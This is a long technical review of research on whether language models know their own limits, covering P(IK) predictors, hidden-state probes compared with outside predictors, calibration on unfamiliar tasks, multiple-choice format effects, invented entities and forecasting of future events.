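Of the two sets of questions, each model gave the higher average P(IK) to the set it got right itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same set, whichever was easier. P(IK) must therefore contain some information specific to each model. But the differences are small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B.

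The pattern could still come from a model's strengths in broad subjects. If the web text had made one model better at questions about television, a predictor trained on that model's record would learn to predict success on television questions. This would be information about the model, but an outsider who saw the same record could learn it too.

A second experiment addressed this by training each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. The two models predicted A's success equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B, but B predicted its own success better than A did (0.8717 against 0.8460). Results were similar on the questions where the models differed.

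Kadavath and colleagues call this mixed but encouraging. One simple reading is that B is a slightly better starting point for any such prediction, and that each model also gets a bonus for predicting itself. The bonus minus B's general advantage is then 0.0002, and their sum is 0.0257, so each is about 0.013. This is still the most direct test of self-knowledge in base models, but such a small bonus from one pair of models could easily be chance variation between training runs.

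### Predictors trained on other models' records

Later work with post-trained models cast more doubt on the idea that models know their own limits. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned models Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor could read the answer, and so could check it against what it knew, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with Llama's 78.3%.

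They then showed the predictor only the question, without the answers. The two models were now about equally good at predicting Llama's success, and about equally good at predicting Qwen's. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model.

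Xiao and colleagues also trained a general predictor, based on Qwen3 8B, on the combined records of eight models and compared it with eight predictors each trained on one model's record. With the same total amount of training, the general predictor did better for all eight models, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. On MMLU, its AUROC was also 0.265 higher than that of Llama 3 70B's own confidence.

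The researchers conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that carries over from model to model and doesn't depend on introspection. The gain from pooling records is good evidence that models share most of their errors. The comparison with Llama's own confidence is less fair, because the general predictor was trained for the task and Llama was not. The general predictor also read the answers, so it could use its own knowledge to find errors. These results could look much the same even if each model had a small private signal about its own correctness.

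*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* tested whether models' stated confidence reflects knowledge of their own limits. It asked 20 post-trained models to say, yes or no, whether they could answer each question from six collections, including general knowledge, law and mathematics. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which ones were hard but differed in how often they said yes. For general knowledge, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence.

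The study then compared the models in pairs. If models have self-knowledge, one that predicts it can answer a question should be more likely to succeed than one that predicts it can't. The correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was only 0.037 on general knowledge, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. Comparing models of similar accuracy matters because a weak model that always predicts failure will appear to have self-knowledge when compared with a strong model that always predicts success, even though neither has any information about individual questions.

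Mathematics was an apparent exception, but the reasoning models often tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Their confidence then reflected the attempt. Attempting a problem is a sensible way to predict success, but it doesn't require a model to have any information about its own limits.

The average yes-or-no judgement of all the models also usually predicted one model's success better than that model's own judgement over 20 repetitions. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the average had an AUROC of 0.750 and the model's own judgement had 0.622. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.751 and 0.731. These results are strong evidence against self-knowledge in what the models report, but weaker evidence about their hidden states, which often contain information that the stated confidence omits.

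### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that a comparison over all questions can hide self-knowledge. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether that model would answer correctly.

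A self-probe reads the target model's hidden states at the end of the question, while an outside probe reads another model's hidden states for the same question. Both train on the target's record of right and wrong answers, so both can learn, for example, that the target is good at questions about sport. Only the self-probe can use information that exists solely inside the target.

Across all questions, the self-probes had no reliable advantage. On factual questions, Gemma's self-probe did somewhat better than the outside probes. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

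The three models agreed in their success or failure on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. With this much agreement, a probe of an outside model's hidden states can predict the target's success without any information specific to the target. Suppose two models each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, with both right on 400, both wrong on 400, and exactly one right on the other 200. If the outside model's hidden states perfectly reveal whether it will succeed, and nothing else, a probe of those states would predict the target's success with an AUROC of 0.80. On the 200 disagreements, its AUROC would be zero.

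Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on the disagreements. If trained on the disagreements alone, an outside probe could have learned to reverse the outside model's signal.

The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. These figures come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and an outsider.

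| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

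In the main experiment, which left out the larger model, the self-probes had a significant advantage on disagreements in all nine combinations of model and factual collection, but no significant advantage in mathematics. More flexible probes gave the same pattern.

The paper puts the factual advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

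(self − outside) / (1 − outside).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the advantage of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. Over all TriviaQA questions, the same calculation gives about 0.75 for the self-probe. So nearly all the information the self-probe detects doesn't help distinguish Gemma from another model. Even at the best layer for each combination, the self-probes of the three smaller models reached only about 0.53 to 0.59 on factual disagreements.

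The advantage may also overstate how much information each target has about itself. The two models usually succeed together, so an outside probe learns to use any signal of the outside model's success. On the disagreements, the outside model's success always means the target's failure, so this signal lowers the outside probe's score. The self-probe could therefore score higher even if the target had no private signal. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the figures at the best layer imply an outside AUROC of about 0.48, slightly below chance, which is consistent with this effect.

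The effect can inflate the self-probe's advantage, but it can't create one unless the outside model's hidden states contain information specific to that model, which is itself self-knowledge. Self-probes did better on factual questions in every pairing of the three models, in both directions, so at least two of the three must have some self-knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues considered a different objection, that the questions on which models disagree are harder, and replied that this would hurt both probes equally. Their reply doesn't address the outside probe's misleading signal, which would hurt only that probe.

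The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew with depth. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving stored facts, and it agrees with the recall signal that Cheang and colleagues found in what appear to be base models. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual collections, so a large part of the prediction of general difficulty must come from how familiar the people and things in the question are.

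The researchers suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can read. Another possible reason for the result is that they recorded the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model started its solution. The models then wrote up to 2,048 tokens, and a mistake made partway through can't be in those earlier states. So the result leaves open whether information about a model's own errors appears while it reasons.

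### Confidence, consistency and difficulty

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They tested ten models, two of them base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B), on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model estimated its accuracy before answering. Before training, stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04 on average. After training, a probe's estimate correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on new topics, and every model improved.

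The researchers compared this trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

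On medical questions, the trained confidence of the post-trained Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across all ten models, confidence tended to follow accuracy on questions similar to the training questions and consistency on less similar ones.

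Yax and colleagues call the first pattern third-person knowledge, because the model has learned its record on familiar topics much as an outsider could. They call the second first-person knowledge, because the model uses how concentrated its own answers are. According to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a calibrated base model needs a closely related ability, predicting its own answers.

The first-person label is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether another model could predict the same consistency just as well. Another model might, since models often split their probability between answers on the same questions. The probe still tracked consistency when it read the middle of the network, which shows that the tracking isn't just a copy of the final answer probabilities.

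Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, provide evidence for this overlap. They gave eight models, apparently all post-trained, mathematics problems from two collections. For each model, they measured a problem's difficulty by the share of the other seven that failed it. One confidence measure, how often a model's answer changed when they reworded the problem, had a correlation with this difficulty of 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on the other. Another, the spread of meanings among a model's sampled answers, reached a correlation of 0.51 on both.

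These correlations remained when Bao and colleagues kept only problems that the model had answered correctly, at 0.55 and 0.42 for rewording and 0.48 and 0.40 for the spread of meanings. They conclude that the measures contain information about difficulty beyond the model's own correctness. The measures could still reflect the model's own chance of success, though, because that chance varies even among problems it answered correctly. A model that solves a problem once may have only a 60% chance of solving it again, and the problems it solves unreliably are probably also the ones that other models fail.

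### Two answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of general difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) shows how much this can change the result. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first and one on the second. A score gives 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question, because right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

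Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a post-trained model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through its layers four times. As the model solved logic puzzles, Kirin used a linear probe on its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

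Much of that gain came from information about how hard the puzzles were. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin gave the comparison predictor facts about each puzzle, such as the number of steps its proof required. The predictor then did about as well as the hidden states, with AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, an improvement that could be due to chance.

When comparing answers to the same question, the probe still ranked the right one above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty can't explain this. But a separate language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens of text scored 72%, and a simple classifier based on word counts scored 75%. On these puzzles, the hidden states gave no clear advantage over the text.

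The signal also seems to depend on how soon the model would state each answer. It was strong when the model would state the wrong answer sooner (76%) and near chance otherwise (52%), which fits a model that reaches a wrong conclusion too quickly. The results were too uncertain to interpret on school mathematics problems, where the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, and on a related version of the model (57%).

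Comparing attempts at the same question rules out general difficulty but not visible signs that one attempt is going badly, so this kind of test needs an outsider too. The test also measures something different from P(IK), because both attempts come from a model with the same stored facts. A model could have good information about which questions it can answer but none about which of its attempts has gone wrong.

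### Is this introspection?

Researchers also debate the wider question of whether models have privileged access to their own states, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. In the best-known positive result, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

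Song and colleagues offer an explanation for both results, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself, so a model could have an advantage in predicting itself without observing its own states in any special way. The 2026 paper accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to the concepts each has learned, but agrees that the results don't show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

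The same explanation could account for the factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found. Llama's hidden states may predict Llama's success best because the other models in the experiment stored facts less similarly. A stricter test would compare them with the hidden states of a near-copy of Llama, trained on the same text in a different order. If the near-copy's states predicted Llama's success equally well, the advantage would depend on shared training, not on access to one particular network. It would still reflect more than the general difficulty of the questions, because it would depend on what the models had learned from that text.

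Evidence about other behaviour is divided. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked post-trained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways on nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own decision helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family did.

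One of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations concerned correctness. They estimated how much of the variation in a model's success rates is specific to that model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's success rates and the average of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result was about 0.04, which leaves almost nothing for self-knowledge to predict. This may seem to conflict with models disagreeing on a fifth of factual questions. But Blandfort and Pawar measured success by subject, and averaging over a subject removes most of the differences on single questions. Two models can both answer 70% of chemistry questions correctly and still miss different ones. Predicting success on whole subjects is therefore a poor test of whether a model has information about particular gaps in its knowledge.

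Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model must represent something about its own representations, such as that it produced an answer by guessing. They also show how easily the privileged access condition fails. In one earlier experiment, instruction-tuned Llama models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' hidden states. But a classifier that saw only the input did as well, and when Singh and colleagues removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

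None of the experiments on correctness meets the second condition. A probe can detect that a model failed to retrieve a fact even if no other part of the model represents that failure. But the dispute about calibration doesn't depend on this condition. Whether a model retrieved a fact can affect its probabilities even if the model has no further representation of the retrieval, just as a weather service can give accurate probabilities without a theory of its own computers. Calibration depends on whether information about retrieval reaches the model's probabilities or stated confidence, and the self-probe experiment tested only whether that information is present in the hidden states.

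## Does calibration hold on material unlike the training text?

If a model copies its confidence from what people write about a question, its calibration should fail on questions nobody has written about. If its confidence depends on information about its own abilities, it might still be calibrated on those questions. Researchers have therefore tested models on newly generated arithmetic problems, questions about invented people, and questions about events that happened after the training text ended.

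Neither result alone would show whether calibration reflects knowledge or imitation, because imitation can carry over to new questions. People hedge more about long multiplications than short ones, so a model that has learned this pattern can hedge sensibly about a multiplication that nobody has written down. The test is stronger where the model's abilities differ from people's, because human hedging is then a poor guide to the model's errors.

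Poor calibration on unfamiliar material doesn't prove imitation either, because real knowledge can generalise badly. Suppose a model has a signal for how easily it recalls an answer, and learns from trivia that a medium signal means a 60% chance of being right. On arithmetic, the same signal might mean 20%. The model could still rank its answers well, and so have a high AUROC, but be poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also predicts calibration only on the kinds of questions the training text covers, however much a model knows.

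### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

In 2022, Lin and colleagues built a test called CalibratedMath from 21 kinds of arithmetic task, subdivided by number of digits and number format. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities in it differed so much from people's. Although GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz, it was much worse than they were at problems such as 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human confidence would have made it badly overconfident in arithmetic.

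Researchers further trained the largest GPT-3 base model, with 175 billion parameters, on examples that each contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a percentage. The percentages came from GPT-3's measured accuracy, not from human expressions of uncertainty. For each sub-task, the researchers had GPT-3 answer 100 questions and labeled every answer with the percentage that were right. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered 51 to "What is 7 less than 58?", but the label was 44% because it got only 44% of such questions right.

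The training questions mostly involved addition and subtraction. One test set, Multiply-divide, used other operations. The other, Multi-answer, had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% across the training sub-tasks and 65% across the Multi-answer sub-tasks, so a model that had only learned to give low percentages would have been underconfident on Multi-answer.

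The table compares the stated percentages with three other sources of confidence. One is a version of GPT-3 that the researchers trained to give P(True). Another gives every answer the same confidence, chosen to score best on the training questions.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, Multi-answer | ECE, Multi-answer | Brier score, Multiply-divide | ECE, Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
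| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The stated percentages did best on Multi-answer, but the comparison favours them. When asked for a prime below 100, GPT-3 can be sure that its answer is prime and still give that particular prime a low probability, because there are 25 to choose from. The constant confidence was also 31 percentage points too low for these questions. We can work out from its scores that GPT-3 got about 58% of them right. A constant 58% would have scored 0.244, only slightly worse than the stated percentages.

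On Multiply-divide, the stated percentages had the worst calibration and did no better than the constant, but they still contained information. An ECE of 0.190 accounts for at least 0.036 of the Brier score, so recalibrating them would have lowered the score to about 0.12 or less, compared with 0.146 for the best possible constant. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that stated confidence generalises reasonably well to both sets is generous. The best Brier score on Multiply-divide came from the base model's answer probabilities, without any training in confidence.

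### Was GPT-3 copying anything?

The strongest evidence against imitation of confidence language comes from a second version of the training, in which Lin and colleagues replaced the percentages with five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. They tried "lowest" to "highest", but arbitrary first names, such as "john" and "tom", worked very slightly better, so they used the names. Nobody uses "tom" to express a level of confidence, so GPT-3 can't have copied this use from human text.

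GPT-3 could have learned a simple rule, such as giving low confidence to sums with large numbers. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On Multiply-divide, its Brier score was 0.177, worse than the 0.127 for the version of GPT-3 that used names. On Multi-answer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.297 and 0.290. The simple rule does not explain the results on Multiply-divide, but it may explain much of what the names conveyed on Multi-answer.

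GPT-3 didn't seem to be translating its answer probabilities into words either. Across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks, the errors in its stated confidence correlated only moderately with the errors in those probabilities.

Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had the relevant information before fine-tuning. When they put 50 random examples from the training set in the base model's prompt, without fine-tuning it, its confidence, averaged over the five most likely tokens, was nearly as well calibrated on both test sets as the fine-tuned model's. Fifty examples cover only a fraction of the tasks and levels of difficulty, so the base model must have used something it had already learned. A linear probe also predicted fairly well whether answers were correct on Multiply-divide, with a Brier score of 0.140, but it used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from a GPT-3 model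 that OpenAI had trained further to compare meanings.

Within a sub-task, right and wrong answers had the same label, so the training taught GPT-3 how often it succeeded at each kind of problem. An outsider with the same records could learn this about GPT-3 too. These results therefore don't show that GPT-3 detected its own mistakes.

The results also suggest that GPT-3 gave a percentage such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in the training examples. When the researchers swapped the sets and trained on Multiply-divide, where labels above 50% were rare, the ECE on Multi-answer rose from 0.164 to 0.407. So even when confidence reflects real information, its level can depend heavily on the examples used to train the model to express it.

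### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar transfer test with P(IK), a trained prediction of whether a model will answer a question correctly. They added an output to a base model with 52 billion parameters and trained the whole network on trivia questions. The target for each question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. They tested this predictor on tasks it had not trained on and compared it with one trained on every task in the table except school mathematics.

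| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

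The predictor trained on trivia was even better at ranking arithmetic questions by the model's chance of answering correctly than at ranking trivia questions. But its probabilities on arithmetic were much less accurate than those of a predictor trained on arithmetic, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.042. On story completion, where the model had to supply a missing word, P(IK) was low for almost everything, and the Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

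P(IK) was too low on most new tasks, so unfamiliar material doesn't always cause overconfidence. Training on more tasks improved calibration overall, but it changed underconfidence on school mathematics to overconfidence. Larger models had higher AUROCs on the new tasks, which suggests that more of the signal carries over as models grow.

These results could still come from a sense of general difficulty, since long sums are hard for most models. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, repeated the transfer test on six newer models and added an outside comparison. Five of the models are post-trained, and the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, is apparently the base version.

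Their probe needs no complicated training. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁), did the same for questions it got wrong (μ₀), and scored a new question with hidden state h by how far it lies along the line from one average to the other:

score(h) = (h − ½(μ₁ + μ₀)) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

The outside classifier was trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, but its inputs were embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. Both were trained only on trivia. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

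| Test questions | Probe of Llama's hidden states | Outside classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.499 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| Generated arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.623 |
| School mathematics | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.540 |

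The outside classifier did better than the probe on trivia but lost much of its accuracy on other subjects. The probe kept most of its accuracy on everything except school mathematics. The other five models showed broadly the same pattern. The outside classifier had probably learned which trivia topics Llama was good at, which is little help in predicting whether Llama can do arithmetic. The probe seems to have detected something more general, such as how readily Llama could produce an answer.

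Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the question text lacks. Their result is good evidence that the signal reflects more than the question's topic, but the outside model they used for comparison only represents the meaning of text. The hidden states of another language model would be a stronger comparison.

The levels transferred badly here too. When the researchers used a cut-off chosen on trivia to predict which birth years Llama would get right, the accuracy was 52%, about the same as guessing, despite the AUROC of 0.722. A probe trained on birth years was 69% accurate. On school mathematics, the trivia probe was 50% accurate and a probe trained on mathematics was 67% accurate. So Llama's hidden states contained information about its success in mathematics that the trivia probe didn't detect. A predictor can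 therefore fail to transfer because it learned the wrong direction, even when the model has the information.

Other probes also transfer best between similar tasks. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), which tested post-trained models, found good transfer between two sets of mathematics problems but no reliable transfer from logic to mathematics. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), a flexible probe trained on trivia answers from Qwen-2.5-3b had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia and 0.57 on PopQA, a question set that covers many obscure subjects. For Llama-3.2-3b, AUROC fell less, from 0.76 to 0.68. Both are names of base models.

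### Articles and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also measured P(IK) with a relevant article placed before the question. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18% without an article and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Across the trivia questions, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

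The predictor had trained only on questions without accompanying text. If it had learned only that rodeo museums are an obscure topic, adding the article should have made little difference to P(IK). But the article would make the question easier for any reader, so the increase doesn't show that P(IK) measures anything specific to the model. P(IK) might also have risen partly because a long passage on the same subject makes the question look familiar.

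The experiments with hints address that possibility. The researchers took school mathematics problems, which neither predictor had trained on, and added partial or complete worked solutions. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution, and rose more consistently for the predictor trained on four tasks.

They then gave that predictor bad hints, which were solutions the model had written that ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints, which came from solutions to other problems. P(IK) was lower with bad hints than with good ones, although the bad hints still partly misled the predictor. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK). The predictor was therefore sensitive to whether the hint fitted the problem and, less reliably, to whether the reasoning was right, not just to the presence of extra text.

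### Adding "none of the above"

A change of format can damage calibration even when the facts are familiar. Kadavath and colleagues' base models became less accurate and less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Twenty solved examples in the prompt didn't help even the largest model, although they could have shown it that this option was sometimes right.

When all the options are ordinary answers, a model only has to compare them. But if the question is who was the first US president, and the options are Barack Obama, Michael Jackson and "none of the above", it has to recognise that neither man is correct, even though Obama is more plausible. The same base model could judge single answers as true or false with good calibration, so it had much of the information it needed but didn't use it well in this format. It may also have learned from exams in its training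 text that "none of the above" is usually wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

Later work suggests that the problem persists after post-training. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) trained a model on such questions and raised its accuracy to 57.7% when "none of the above" was the right answer, still well below its accuracy on standard questions.

Models are less likely to reject every listed answer when the wrong answers are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models, apparently post-trained, on questions where the only right answer was "none of the above". The models chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the other options were random. When the other options were plausible, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on general knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Without that option,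 they chose wrong answers on the court cases with an average confidence between 0.74 and 0.87. A model can therefore give an option a high probability merely because it looks better than the others.

### New wordings and longer lists

In Kissling and colleagues' test on Wikidata facts, averaging over five wordings seemed to correct base models' overconfidence, but the calibration errors with one wording and with five were measured on different sets of answers. When different wordings led to different answers, the researchers kept the one with the lowest confidence. This probably lowered accuracy as well as confidence, so the improvement doesn't show how well calibrated the original answers would be after averaging.

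The number of options also had a large effect. OPT-6.7B had a calibration error of 0.323 on another set of facts with four options per question, about twice its error on the Wikidata facts. The different facts don't seem to be the main reason, because when Kissling and colleagues cut the Wikidata questions to five options, GPT-2 large, another base model, had an error of 0.33 at almost the same accuracy.

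Calibration on a short list of options doesn't guarantee calibration on an open question about the same fact, partly because the probabilities of the listed options must sum to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% and one wrong answer 10%, and splits the rest among many other answers. If those two are the only options listed, its confidence in the right answer rises to 75%. Accuracy also rises when there are fewer wrong answers, but not necessarily by the same amount.

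Rewording seems to matter less for post-trained models. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with five versions of a multiple-choice prompt and found no clear differences in calibration, although errors were higher on law and engineering questions than on other subjects. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.986 out of 1 for robustness when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, and 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence. High robustness is only weakly reassuring, because a model that stated 95% confidence in every answer would be perfectly robust.

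### People who don't exist

The clearest test of calibration on unfamiliar facts uses a small base model whose training text expressed no human uncertainty. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. The biographies stated six attributes of each person, such as birthplace, university and employer, as plain facts. The researchers then tested the model on 16,000 invented people who had not appeared in training.

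A calibrated model should give a stranger the overall distribution of each attribute. If 100 employers are equally common, each should get 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. If the model instead puts 50% on one employer and divides the rest evenly, its expected loss is

−0.01 ln 0.5 − 0.99 ln(0.5 / 99) ≈ 5.24 nats.

The model had a higher loss on people who weren't in its training text than a model with no knowledge of individuals, so it was overconfident about them. This overconfidence appeared at about the same point in training as its knowledge of the people who were in the text. It can't have come from imitating overconfident writers, because the text contained no expressions of confidence and no conflicting answers. This is direct evidence that poor calibration on unfamiliar material doesn't establish that a model is imitating human uncertainty.

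The model was still less confident about people who weren't in its training text than about people who were. On average, it gave its most likely prediction a lower probability and spread its probabilities more widely. Its answer probabilities therefore partly reflected the limits of its knowledge, even though they were miscalibrated.

Larger models may do better because web text constantly introduces unfamiliar names, and the loss penalises confident guesses about them. But Zucchet and colleagues found little change when they gradually added new people during training, so exposure to new names may not be enough.

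### Invented things and scarce facts

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether a large model can detect unfamiliar things. It matched invented entities with real ones of the same type, such as a mineral with a mineral, and had the model complete prompts such as "Is it real or fictional? It is". The average probability of being real that the original model gave was 0.946 for the real entities and 0.008 for the invented ones.

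This is very good discrimination on names that nobody had written about, but the task is easier than judging an answer. An invented name may look invented, and the fact that the model has never seen it is a strong clue by itself. Confident text can also weaken a model's ability to recognise inventions. After training on confident documents about things that don't exist, the difference between the two averages fell from 0.938 to 0.620, while the real entities still looked real.

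In *FictionalQA* (2025), larger Llama models beat chance on four-option questions about fictional events before training on any of the fictional documents. The options must have contained clues, so a model with some confidence in its answers to such questions isn't necessarily overconfident.

A more practical test uses real facts that few people have written about. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two post-trained models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to state their confidence before they answered. The study compared English trivia, the same trivia in Marathi (an Indian language), and Marathi questions on local topics.

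| Model | ECE, English trivia | ECE, translated trivia | ECE, local questions | AUROC, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.558 |

Translation had a modest effect on calibration, but local questions made it much worse, and stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. We would expect this if the models' confidence depended mainly on how familiar a question looks, since a question about a well-known type of local subject can look easy even when the model lacks the particular fact. These results come from confidence stated by post-trained models, whose answer probabilities or hidden states might still have contained a better signal.

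### Events after the training text ends

No writer of a model's training text could have known the outcome of an event that happened after that text ended. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, collected 3,000 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and gave six Claude and Qwen models only the questions. On events after the training cutoff, the four Claude models, which are post-trained, had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 for a predictor that used only the overall frequency of outcomes.

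The Claude models therefore had some information about which events were more likely, but they beat the simple predictor by only 11% to 15%. Newer and larger Claude versions did not do significantly better, and the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was not significantly better than the simple predictor. Imitation could still explain the gain, because the training text contains many human forecasts of elections, prices and sports, and a model could learn how good forecasters reason and apply that reasoning to new events.

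*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) derived forecasts from token probabilities instead of stated figures, about eight months before the outcomes were checked, and reached a similar Brier score of 0.186. The paper describes this as 26% better than chance, where chance means always forecasting 50%. But if only 30% of the events had happened, always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, so much of an improvement over 50% can come from matching the overall frequency alone.

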